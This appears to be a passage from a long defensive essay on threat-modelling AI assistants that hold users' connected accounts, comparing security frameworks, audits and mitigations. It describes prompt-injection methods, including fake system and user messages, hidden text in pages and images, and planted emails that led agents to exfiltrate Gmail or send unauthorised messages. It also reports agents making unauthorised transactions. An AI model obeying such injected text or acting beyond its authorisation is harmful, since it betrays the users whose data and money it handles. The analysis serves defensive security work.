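In the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) come closest to addressing connected accounts. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, quotes the definition of ASI02, in which an agent "operates within its authorized privileges" but uses a tool unsafely. A permission check would therefore not catch the misuse. ASI03 covers confused deputies and access that lingers in an agent's memory. Neither entry requires counting the accounts connected to an agent.

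ASI08 covers harm that grows by spreading from agent to agent. It describes a single fault that "propagates across autonomous agents, compounding into system-wide harm". A breach in which thieves copy 200,000 people's tokens from one company could fall outside ASI08 altogether, because those people's assistants need never have exchanged a message.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the same risks for a product with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. It attaches a named incident to six of the ten entries and calls the risks the "lived experience" of early adopters. That is a bit strong, since its example for ASI01 is EchoLeak, which no criminal is known to have used. The incidents show that each kind of attack can happen, but not how often.

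### MAESTRO and ATLAS

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, introduced MAESTRO in 2025 for systems of AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers: the model, the data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the other agents and services around the system. An analyst lists the threats in each layer, then the threats that cross layers, and rates them. The cross-layer step suits connected accounts quite well, because hidden text that manipulates the model can lead to the theft of stored data.

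The Cloud Security Alliance's severity ratings for OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, do not show how many people a threat could harm. Its MAESTRO analysis rated gradual manipulation of the model over a long conversation "High" and exposure of the key for the model provider "Critical". OpenClaw keeps that key in a settings file on the owner's machine, so one exposed file usually harms one owner. A key shared by every user of a hosted assistant would presumably also be rated "Critical", although its exposure could harm millions.

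ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate aim, and by technique, which is the way of achieving it. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) mapped four OpenClaw cases, all from a ten-day period, onto the catalogue:

1. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and could read the credentials for connected applications.
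2. Researchers published a poisoned skill that, with the help of flaws in the registry's software, recorded more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
3. A single click on a malicious link could take over the owner's machine within milliseconds.
4. A web page could plant lasting instructions in the assistant and let an attacker send it new orders later.

Two of these descriptions include the kind of numbers a threat model needs, but only as narrative detail. The accompanying table has columns for tactic, technique, weakness, maturity and mitigation, but none for how many people a technique could reach.

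ATLAS's maturity rating records whether researchers have demonstrated a technique or attackers have used it. MITRE treats it as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". Of the methods this investigation covers, ATLAS marks supply-chain compromise and theft through an agent's own tools as already in real use, and nearly all the rest as demonstrated. Maturity is the closest ATLAS comes to measuring attackers' interest. But ATLAS rates techniques rather than products, so a technique has the same rating for OpenClaw as for a rival with 50 users, and the rating stays the same if a provider's users double. It also changes only after someone has attacked.

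ATLAS is clearer about connected accounts. MITRE writes that as integrations multiply, "the attack surface expands dramatically", but offers no way to work out by how much.

### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The US standards body NIST is still adapting its guidance to agents. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, says that fitting NIST's profile for generative AI to autonomous agents "remains a work in progress". In August 2025 NIST proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of them. In February 2026 it asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and decide what each one may access. The second project is directly relevant to connected accounts, because services often can't tell a dot's request from Ruth's own.

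Unlike the newer agent methods, NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment has the analyst rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how specifically the adversary is going after the organisation). A provider could raise those ratings as its product became more popular, but the guide has no rule for doing so. Its scale of harm can reflect the number of users only if the analyst decides that it should.

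*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, divides an agent into the model, the surrounding safeguards, the software that runs multi-step tasks, and the tools. It describes the risk of connected accounts more plainly than the other documents, saying that the potential damage "scales directly with the level of trust and permissions a user has granted". In its example, a hidden instruction that does little harm in a tightly restricted agent could leak data from an agent with access to files and stored credentials.

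That sentence is about one user. The brief has no equivalent for a flaw that exposes all users at once, and it treats attackers' interest as fixed. It reasonably makes users partly responsible for deciding what to connect. But while Ruth can disconnect her Drive, she can't control how many other people use the same assistant, and only the provider knows that number.

| Method | Users exposed to one flaw | Accounts reachable from one user | Attackers' interest as the product grows |
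|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Silent, though DREAD scored it | Only if the analyst draws them | Silent |
| OWASP's agent list | Only harm that spreads between agents | ASI02 and ASI03, without a count | Silent |
| MAESTRO | No separate count | Can appear as cross-layer threats | Silent |
| ATLAS | Only in some case descriptions | Grows with integrations, without a formula | Changes only after a technique's first use |
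| NIST's 2012 risk guide | Can affect the rating of harm | Can affect the rating of harm | Has ratings for intent and targeting, but no link to growth |
| Frontier Model Forum | Silent | Damage rises with permissions | Silent |

These methods allow an analyst to add the missing numbers. Two published reviews of real products show how much of this analysts do in practice.

### Comet before its launch

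Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before release. Comet's sidebar assistant can read pages and browsing history and operate the browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the April 2025 audit.

The threat model's two main trust zones are the user's machine, which holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. The team then traced the assistant's tools as paths between the two zones and looked for ways to extract private data through them. It assumed an attacker who controls a web page that the user asks Comet to summarise, and who needs no access to the user's machine or to Perplexity.

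Four tricks worked: false instructions for summarising the page, fake security checks, fake system instructions, and fake user messages. The team used them to build five attacks, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. In most of them, a harmless-looking address on the attacker's site redirected the assistant to Gmail, where the user was already logged in and no consent screen or narrow scope restricted the assistant's access.

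One of the attacks worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fake. A result this sensitive to wording is weak evidence of how the next version of the model would respond, or of whether an attacker who tries a hundred variations would succeed.

Trail of Bits lists nothing as out of scope and gives no success rates or likelihood ratings. Gmail is the only account in its examples, although the same route could presumably lead to other sites where the user was logged in. The diagram shows cookies as one item in the first zone, so it looks the same whether the user is logged in to two sites or sixty. The lack of user numbers is easier to excuse, because Comet had no public users yet.

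Perplexity's security lead credited the audit with helping to close security gaps before Comet launched. But a month after the launch, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Comet still passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. Tom's Hardware describes how Brave used a Reddit post to take over a user's Perplexity account. PPC Land reported that in October 2025 Brave found another attack, in which the assistant read nearly invisible text in an image when the user asked about a screenshot. These reports don't show whether the first fixes failed or Brave found new ways around them. The audit ended in the spring, so it could not cover what users faced by October.

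### What the OpenClaw project publishes

OpenClaw's maintainers have published much more, across several pages that are not always consistent. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a draft that its community keeps updating, and it has five trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and other apps | Pairing codes and lists of allowed senders |
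| Session isolation | Messages passed to one of several conversations | Separate sessions, with tool rules for each agent |
| Tool execution | Commands that the model proposes | A sandbox, or approval by the owner |
| External content | Web pages, emails and automatic notifications | Marks around outside text and a warning to the model |
| Supply chain | Skills from ClawHub | Scans, moderation and a minimum account age |

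The minimum age is now 14 days, up from about a week at the time of the ClawHavoc campaign.

The attackers are people who message the assistant, people who write content it reads, dishonest publishers of skills, and thieves who get malware onto the owner's machine. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the project trusts a single owner or a team whose members trust one another, and anyone who can edit the settings files. The project doesn't support mutually hostile users on one installation, because anyone who can message the agent can use all the tools its owner has given it.

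That describes pooled access as clearly as any of the general methods does. By default, an agent can also read the transcripts of every other agent on the same installation unless it runs in a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Security* adds that an agent with the messaging tool can send messages through any connected chat service. Someone who misled it on Telegram could perhaps get it to write to the owner's contacts on WhatsApp.

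An older version of the OpenClaw threat model did not explicitly rule anything out of scope. The current version refers to a list of reports that the project won't treat as vulnerabilities, including exposure to the public internet and prompt injection that bypasses no other protection. The public exposure exclusion resembles MITRE's first case, which involved hundreds of open control panels.

The second exclusion is defensible, even though the same threat model rates direct prompt injection "Critical". The project explains that owners should "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage by other means. If there will always be some wording that manipulates the model, each new example is not a new flaw, and maintainers who investigated them all would have little time for other work.

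But the exclusion depends on there being another protection to bypass. According to the trust model, a default installation for a single trusted owner lets the agent run commands on the machine without asking. A hidden instruction that ran a command there would apparently break no rule, and the project would close any report of it. OpenClaw's page on its security programme says instead that the agent must, by default, ask before it runs an unlisted command, and that "nothing is out of scope". An owner who read only that page would think the assistant safer than the trust model suggests.

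OpenClaw's threat model contains 22 threats and rates 13 of them in its risk table. It rates direct prompt injection, malicious skills, and credential theft by a skill as critical. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* explains the remaining risk of credential theft by noting that "skills run with agent privileges". The risk table places ordinary token theft one level lower. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)* states that the tokens are stored unencrypted on disk, protected only by file permissions.

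The ratings are less convincing. Credential theft by a skill and the running of unauthorised commands both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet the first is rated "Critical" overall and the second "High". Two other threats both have high likelihood and medium impact, but one is rated "High" and the other "Medium". The overall ratings must depend on something besides likelihood and impact, possibly the number of people affected, but the table doesn't include an explanation.

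A malicious skill with five users therefore gets the same rating as one with 50,000. The project does consider scale once someone reports a flaw. On its security programme page, "mass data exposure" counts as critical, with a 7-day target for a fix, while a serious flaw of "single-user scope" gets 30 days. The same distinction would fit in the risk table. Growth would be harder to add, because the maintainers of self-hosted software can't easily tell how many people run it.

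### A worked example with 10 million users

Suppose a hosted assistant called Errand has 10 million users. Errand and its numbers are invented. It reads mail, calendars and files, and can send email. It stores most access tokens itself but pays a token broker to manage connections to less common services. Two percent of its users have set up such connections. One in ten email recipients uses Errand.

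The threat model for Errand has four trust boundaries: between strangers' text and the model, between a proposed tool call and an executed one, between the user's device and Errand's servers, and between Errand and the broker. The attackers are criminals who send bulk email, buyers of data stolen by infostealers, and a skilled group that can break into a company. Break-ins at Google or Microsoft are out of scope because Errand can't prevent them.

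The number of users exposed in one event follows from these assumptions:

- Injection by email: 1 million messages × 10 percent using Errand × 0.5 percent success = 500 users.
- Breach of the broker: 10 million users × 2 percent = 200,000 users.
- Theft from a device: one user per infection.

Suppose also that criminals run one email campaign a month, that the broker has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, and that infostealers reach 20,000 devices with an Errand session. Blast radius here means accounts lost per victim, because another column already counts the victims. An infostealer takes 15 accounts, since it copies the sessions for everything the device is logged in to. The broker holds 3 accounts for each user. An injection typically reaches 2 accounts, one to read data from and one to send it out.

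| Route | Events per year | Users per event | Accounts per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection by email | 12 (second) | 500 (second) | 2 (third) |
| Breach of the broker | 0.05 (third) | 200,000 (first) | 3 (second) |
| Theft from a device | 20,000 (first) | 1 (third) | 15 (first) |

The threats rank differently in each column. A team that looked only at its incident log would work on infected devices and might not think about the broker, since the broker would be breached in only one year in 20. But a single breach would have as many victims as ten years of device theft.

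Multiplying across each row gives an average yearly loss of 300,000 accounts through devices, 30,000 through the broker and 12,000 through injection. The device figure overstates Errand's contribution, because an infostealer would have taken most of those accounts anyway. If Errand adds only 2 of the 15, it contributes 40,000 of the device losses, not far above the broker's 30,000.

A full model would also have a row for a breach of Errand's own token store, which could expose all 10 million users. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, an average of 10,000 users would be exposed each year, the same as for the broker.

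Suppose Errand doubles to 20 million users and 20 percent of email recipients. If attackers behave as before, the average number of victims doubles on every route. But criminals now earn twice as much per injection message, so they may send more. If they also double their campaigns, yearly victims of injection rise from 6,000 to 24,000. The second doubling comes from attackers' interest, which the published methods leave out. Nobody has measured how strongly criminals would respond, so Errand's team should record the size of that response as an assumption.

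### Guesses, and what ranges can settle

Critics could object that these estimates multiply guesses by other guesses. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a breach at a particular broker, and people can mistake "200,000 users" for a finding when they see it on a slide. An executive who wants to postpone the work can also pick a lower guess.

Ratings such as "high" and "medium" are guesses, just as numerical estimates are, but they make disagreement harder to notice because one person's "high" may mean 10 percent a year and another's 90. OpenClaw's table gives different results for the same pair of ratings, and readers can't check why. With numbers, a critic can identify which estimate is wrong.

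A team can also use ranges instead of single figures. For Errand, it might assume that 0.1 to 2 percent of injection attempts succeed and that the broker serves 1 to 5 percent of users.

| Route | Users per event | Events per year | Average users per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection by email | 100 to 2,000 | 3 to 48 | 300 to 96,000 |
| Breach of the broker | 100,000 to 500,000 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
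| Theft from a device | 1 | 5,000 to 80,000 | 5,000 to 80,000 |

The ranges for the yearly averages overlap almost completely, so they don't establish which route harms the most people over time. The ranges for users affected per event don't overlap, and the smallest broker breach affects 50 times as many users as the largest email campaign. If Errand's main worry is a single event it could not cope with, the broker ranks first, whatever the true values within these ranges are.

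The success rate of injection seems worth measuring next. The yearly figure for injection varies by a factor of 320, compared with 100 for the broker and 16 for devices. Part of that uncertainty comes from the success rate, which Errand can test on its own product.

The ends of an estimated range can be wrong as well as the middle. A million emails would reach 100,000 Errand users. If one message worked on nearly all of them, because they share the same model, the campaign would be as large as the smallest broker breach, and the two kinds of attack could no longer be clearly ranked by size. The upper estimate of 2 percent therefore depends on the assumption that no such message exists, and the team should record that assumption next to the number.

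### What should trigger a revision

Comet's audit came before launch, and OpenClaw's threat model has no fixed rule for when to revisit a rating. A yearly review would be too slow for products that change every few weeks. Four kinds of event should each trigger a review of the estimates, ideally before a change reaches users.

The most frequent reason to review a threat model is a new connector. It can give an attacker a capability that was missing for stealing data, and it may also put more users' access tokens in one place. If Errand added a popular service through its broker and the share of users who relied on the broker rose from 2 to 10 percent, a breach would expose 1 million people instead of 200,000. New kinds of input also call for a review, as Comet's screenshots showed.

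A new power to act can matter more than a new account. In the hypothetical chain behind the 0.5 percent success rate, only a quarter of the model's attempted actions went through. If Errand began sending email without asking and every attempt went through, the rate would rise to 2 percent and each campaign would hijack 2,000 users. An assistant can also gain such powers without anyone noticing. OpenClaw had a manually maintained list of settings that the model must not change. The list did not keep up as settings were added, and GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that the model could then alter sensitive ones.

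The team needs to decide in advance how much growth counts as a jump in users, because no single moment stands out when growth is steady. Each doubling would be a reasonable threshold. The share of recipients who use Errand matters as well as the total number of users, because it determines whether bulk attacks are worthwhile. A contract that puts Errand on every desk in a large company should therefore count as a jump even if it adds only 1 percent to the user base.

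The last trigger for reviewing an estimate is the first known real attack on the product or a similar one. In October 2026, phishing emails carried hidden text meant for assistants. Every provider of a mail assistant should then have reviewed its estimate of the number of campaigns, because any estimate that assumed criminals had not yet started was out of date. Providers could leave their estimated success rate unchanged, since nobody has shown that the text fooled any assistant.

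## Limiting what a compromised assistant can do

Each estimate for Errand is the product of several numbers, and a provider can try to reduce any of them. Most ways of doing so also make the assistant slower or less useful.

| What the defence reduces | Examples | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that an attack works | Training against an automated attacker; screening outside text | Little, unless the model starts refusing honest requests |
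| The blast radius | Narrow scopes, logged-out browsing, limits on sites | Tasks that need several accounts at once |
| The number of users hit before a fix | Staged releases, monitoring, mass revocation of tokens | Early access to features, some privacy, and connections that stop without warning |
| The attacker's profit | Delays, spending caps and reversals | Urgent purchases |

### Training a model against an automated attacker

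OpenAI uses a language model to attack its own browser agent. It trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts so that it learns what works. In December 2025 OpenAI described a loop that runs from finding an attack to fixing it:

1. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
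3. The attacker revises the text and repeats the test several times before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.
5. Users get the new version, and the attacker starts again on that one.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the reply and sent the letter.

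GPT-Red, the later form of this attacker, trains alongside the models it attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), it earns a reward for each successful attack, and the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. If they didn't have to finish the task, they could become safe by refusing to do anything. OpenAI says the training did not affect normal abilities, but its announcement gives no figures to support this.

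GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of test scenarios, while human testers found them in 13 percent. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at attacks that hide instructions in images. A model trained mainly with GPT-Red may therefore be less prepared for attacks like the screenshot attack on Comet.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the model behind dots, resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23 percent. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. The tests use the same kind of attacker that Astra trained against, so they probably overstate its resistance. On a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra was 8.5 percent, compared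 with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tested dots on 100 simulated mailboxes, each containing 334 ordinary emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, and GPT-Red also failed in all 2,638 attempts in which it rewrote an email after seeing how the dot had responded. Human testers did find weaknesses, and OpenAI released dots while it was still working on some of them. It argued that the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

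### Anthropic's training and screening

Anthropic similarly trains Claude by hiding injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to follow them. Separate classifiers scan all untrusted text in the model's input and change Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack.

Anthropic tested attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Chrome extension with and without safeguards. The attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 percent with an older set of safeguards, and 1.4 percent with the improved set. The improved safeguards therefore stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would have fooled the model.

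More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that this model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Ruth shouldn't choose an assistant by comparing Opus 5's 2.0 percent with Astra's 8.5 percent, because the two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards.

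Even for a single model, an attack's success rate depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time (57.1 percent with safeguards). Some of the test situations must have been much harder to attack than others, because 200 independent attempts at the single-attempt rate would almost always have included a success.

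### How much a very low success rate helps

OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved", which led Fortune (2025) to ask whether agents can ever work safely across the open web. Even a perfect test score is consistent with OpenAI's view, because a test covers only the attacks it includes. The test is also a small sample. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the usual 95 percent limit), or 2.3 percent for the 129 browser scenarios.

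For the 16,600 emails sent to dots, the figure is 0.018 percent. This is optimistic, since the emails went to only 100 mailboxes and GPT-Red wrote all the attacks. Even as a rough figure, it considerably changes the attacker's expected profit. If a message costs a tenth of a cent and a victim is worth $10, the break-even share at that success rate is about 56 percent, up from 2 percent in the original example. Bulk email would lose money almost everywhere except inside companies that use the assistant. But if a victim is worth $1,000, the break-even share is only about 0.6 percent.

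Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, was unimpressed by this kind of progress because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". He argued that a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. That is right about a spy who wants Ruth's mail in particular and can keep trying, but less so about criminals who write to strangers, because their average message has to earn more than it costs to send.

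Neither kind of attacker has to use the attacks that OpenAI tested. If someone finds a new message that works on nearly every user's assistant, the average from those tests no longer applies, and the damage depends on what the assistant can access.

### Limits on tokens and scopes

Narrowing a token's scope limits what a hijacked assistant or a thief with a copied token can do. Keeping tokens out of the model's input does less, because it stops hidden instructions from making the model reveal a token but not from making it request a search that the surrounding software carries out.

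Short token lifetimes offer limited protection. The Salesloft Drift thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases within minutes, so a token that expired after an hour would not have stopped them. An assistant that works overnight also needs a longer-lived refresh token. A provider could make Ruth approve access again every day, but her dot would stop working whenever she forgot. A better option is to tie the token to a secret key on the provider's servers, which some OAuth systems support. A copied token is then useless without the key, and Ruth notices no difference. An intruder who controls those servers may still be able to use both the token and the key.

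A more basic problem with narrow scopes is that users often can't choose them, as with ChatGPT's apps and GWS Connector. In these cases the connector's developer has decided how much access a thief would get, so advising users to "grant only what you need" doesn't help them much.

The central token store also remains a target, however narrow each token is. In the earlier example, OpenAI held 30 million tokens worth $10 each, and a break-in cost $1 million. A provider can divide such a store into compartments with separate keys. With 300 compartments, each would hold 100,000 tokens worth $1 million in total, so a thief who broke into one would only recover the cost of the break-in. This works only if the thief has to break into each compartment separately, and one flaw may open them all if they run the same software.

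### Giving the agent its own identity

Services could impose their own limits if they knew when an agent was acting. *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by the security company Token, describes an in-house agent that operated Token's product through the user's login. The server could not distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Token could fix this because it controlled both the agent and the product. It made the agent identify itself, logged its actions, made dashboards read-only for it and prevented it from saving anything without the user's approval.

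If Ruth's dot had its own identity, the supermarket could let it reorder her usual groceries but not change the delivery address, and she could cut it off without logging herself out. The standards for this are incomplete. A draft called Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which agent sent a request, but not which person the agent is working for. Another draft, WebMCP, lets a site list the actions an agent may call and mark which are consequential, but those actions still run with all the user's rights. The gap is real, although Token has an interest in it because it sells identity products. Most of the work falls to websites, each of which has to add support before its customers benefit.

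### Logged-out browsing and limits on sites

A browser agent with no logins has very little for an attacker to steal. OpenAI recommends the logged-out mode in Atlas for any task that doesn't need an account. Ruth could use this mode to research a holiday. For other tasks, OpenAI suggests logging in only to the sites required. However, Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* points out that most of the jobs that make such agents attractive, including handling mail, support tickets and banking, need a login, and Zenity Labs expects users to choose convenience almost every time.

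Chrome takes a less drastic approach by letting its auto-browse agent visit only the sites that the task requires, according to The Hacker News. The agent must also get a person's approval before high-stakes actions such as payments or mass emails. A site limit should block the detour to Gmail that worked in the Comet audit, because the user had only asked for a summary of another page.

Limiting the agent to a list of permitted sites would not help Ruth when the task involves Gmail, since the attacker's email and her private mail are on the same site. A task can also require an unexpected site, such as a hotel's separate payment page, and the agent must then stop or get the list extended. If a malicious page can get the model to treat its address as necessary for the task, the limit gives little protection, so the decision to extend the list should depend on Ruth's request and not on the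 page's content.

### The Rule of Two for a mail assistant

Meta published its *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025 as a way to design agents while models can't reliably resist prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes input that an attacker could have written.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

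An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but is broader, because C includes actions that don't steal data, such as deleting a file.

An assistant that reads outside mail, sees private files and can send messages has all three properties. Only one of them is practical for its designer to remove.

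Removing A means the assistant handles only mail from people Ruth knows, but an attacker who breaks into a friend's account would still be able to reach the assistant.

Disconnecting her files isn't enough to remove B, because her mailbox also contains private data. Removing B completely would mean showing the assistant each new message without giving it access to the rest of her mail. It could then label messages as urgent or not, but it couldn't check what she had promised someone last week.

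That leaves C. The assistant can read everything and write drafts, but Ruth sends them herself. The designer also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave, such as images that load from a URL the model generates. Ruth still saves the time it takes to find information and write a reply, but she can no longer have her mail answered while she sleeps, which is much of what OpenAI advertises dots for.

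A designer can also split the work between sessions. One session reads the dentist's email and returns only a date and a time. A second session, which has no access to the email, adds them to the calendar. The split fails if the first session can pass on free text, because the text could contain hidden instructions.

Long-running assistants make this separation harder. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks whose permissions changed, often without the user saying so. It flagged moderate violations in 8.6 percent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. The violations included carrying information between unrelated tasks, though none caused a severe breach. No attacker was involved, so starting a fresh session for each job seems sensible even when prompt injection isn't a concern.

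### Watching the path from untrusted text to a risky action

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) starts from a similar idea. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the assistant, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An email from a stranger is a source, and opening a web address that contains Ruth's data is a sink. OpenAI tries to make sure even a fooled model can't take a dangerous action without a check.

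One reason to limit what a compromised assistant can do is that filters on incoming text miss the better attacks. One email that researchers reported in 2025 read like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring. It claimed that the assistant had full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's mail. To catch it, a filter would have to determine that no such system existed.

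Before ChatGPT opens an address, OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether the request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Searches that contain no private details go ahead without interruption, so Safe Url limits the assistant's usefulness much less than cutting off the web altogether would.

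The method depends on a complete list of sinks. In the attack Check Point demonstrated, the stolen email reached the attacker through a service shared by many ChatGPT sessions, so it didn't have to pass through an outside web address.

In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tested a stricter design called CaMeL. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, before the system reads any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a policy. CaMeL completed 77 percent of a standard set of test tasks with provable security, while an unprotected system completed 84 percent. That seven-point drop is small enough for some uses, but a plan fixed in advance works poorly for an assistant that must read email to determine what to do.

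### Approving by habit

Several of these defences end by asking the user for approval. Zenity Labs argues that people trust the agent, tire of interruptions and eventually approve requests without reading them. It says users of the coding tool Cursor do this. A dot that asked Ruth 20 questions a day would ask 7,300 in a year, and she would have to notice one from an attacker among thousands of harmless ones. Zenity Labs gives no approval rates, but if Ruth approved 90 percent of malicious requests, the confirmation step would reduce successful attacks by only a tenth.

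An attacker may also influence the approval question. Zenity Labs describes a case in which the model asks Ruth to approve something that sounds harmless and then does something else. Ordinary software can prevent this by generating the question from the actual tool call, including the recipient's full address and the name of the attached file. Safe Url does part of this when it shows the information that would be sent out.

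Users also can't rely on a check that appears only sometimes. Zenity Labs found that Atlas asked before opening some embedded links but opened others automatically. When Willison tried GitHub and an online bank in October 2025, Watch Mode did not start on either site, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

In OpenAI's tests on deliberately confusing simulated office tasks, models made fewer unauthorised transactions when given a policy on when to ask for approval. The rate fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it). The results don't include how often the models interrupted the user or how many tasks they finished, so they don't show whether the policy made the models less useful.

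A second model can take over some approvals. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate model examines risky commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI adapted it for dots and tested it on actions the user had not authorised. It did slightly less well when the user's permission was ambiguous. Repetition doesn't make such a reviewer less careful, but it is also a language model, so text that fools the assistant may fool it too. It makes most sense as a way to save Ruth's attention for the few actions she would regret most, such as sending a file to a new address.

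### Reaching fewer users before a fix

When a defence fails, the number of victims depends on how many people had the vulnerable feature and how long it stayed vulnerable. A provider can limit how many people have the feature by releasing each new connector in stages. If Errand gave a connector to 1 percent of its 10 million users for the first month, a serious flaw found in that month would expose 100,000 people, though the other 9.9 million would have to wait for the feature.

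However, a first month without attacks is only weak evidence that the connector is safe. One percent of Errand's users make up 0.1 percent of email recipients, well below the 2 percent break-even share in the earlier example. Criminals who email people at random would have no reason to attack the connector until many more people had it. The provider therefore has to attack it during the trial or pay others to do so. OpenAI, for example, offers rewards to outside researchers who report new routes for prompt injection.

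Monitoring across all users helps a provider stop attacks sooner. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in October 2025 that the company had prioritised systems that identify and block attack campaigns quickly. Willison doubted most of the other defences but liked this one. However, monitoring is expensive and reduces users' privacy. OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool use for customers for signs of misbehaviour, which it says takes significant computing power, and somebody has to protect the resulting records.

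If thieves have copied tokens, the provider needs to revoke them in bulk. Suppose thieves break into Errand's token broker, which serves 200,000 users, and can copy 10,000 users' data an hour. They need 20 hours to copy everything, so the broker can protect 180,000 users if it revokes all the tokens after two hours, but none if it spends a day investigating first.

Acting that quickly will sometimes mean responding to a false alarm. If each of the 200,000 users then needs three minutes to reconnect, they lose a total of 10,000 hours, and some scheduled tasks fail in the meantime. That is fairly minor harm compared with 180,000 stolen mailboxes. A broker can also disturb fewer people by first revoking the tokens that someone is using from an unfamiliar address.

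An assistant has to notice if its permission is withdrawn while it is working. OpenAI tested this by changing the rules in the middle of tasks, and dots passed in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission itself changed. The results are encouraging, but the test was small. Revoking the assistant's token is a stronger guarantee, because Google rejects a revoked token whether or not the dot notices the change.

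### Making stolen money harder to keep

A payment delay can make a hijack unprofitable, even though it doesn't prevent one. Suppose Errand holds every payment to a new payee for 24 hours and alerts the user's phone, and 80 percent of victims cancel in time. The attacker's average revenue per victim falls from $10 to $2, which raises the break-even share from 2 to 10 percent. Errand users make up only 10 percent of recipients, so the attacker can never recover the cost of finding the flaw.

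If every payment is delayed by a day, Ruth's dot can't buy her a ticket for a train that leaves tonight. A provider can keep most of the benefit by delaying only payments that are large, hard to reverse or go to somebody new. Groceries delivered to Ruth's usual address need no delay, but gift subscriptions and gift cards do because a thief can resell them within minutes.

Sensibly set spending caps limit losses even when an attacker completely fools the model. OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer service worker whose company expects callers to deceive staff sometimes, and therefore uses software to limit the refunds staff can give. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The system enforced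 its minimum price of $0.50, but that minimum was too low to prevent the loss.

Limits on payments do not protect data. A bank can return stolen money, but nobody can make a leaked contract or medical letter private again. A short delay on outgoing mail would give Ruth a chance to cancel a message, but it would not stop data sent out as part of a web address. For a user with sensitive files and little money, limits on access therefore matter much more than limits on payments.

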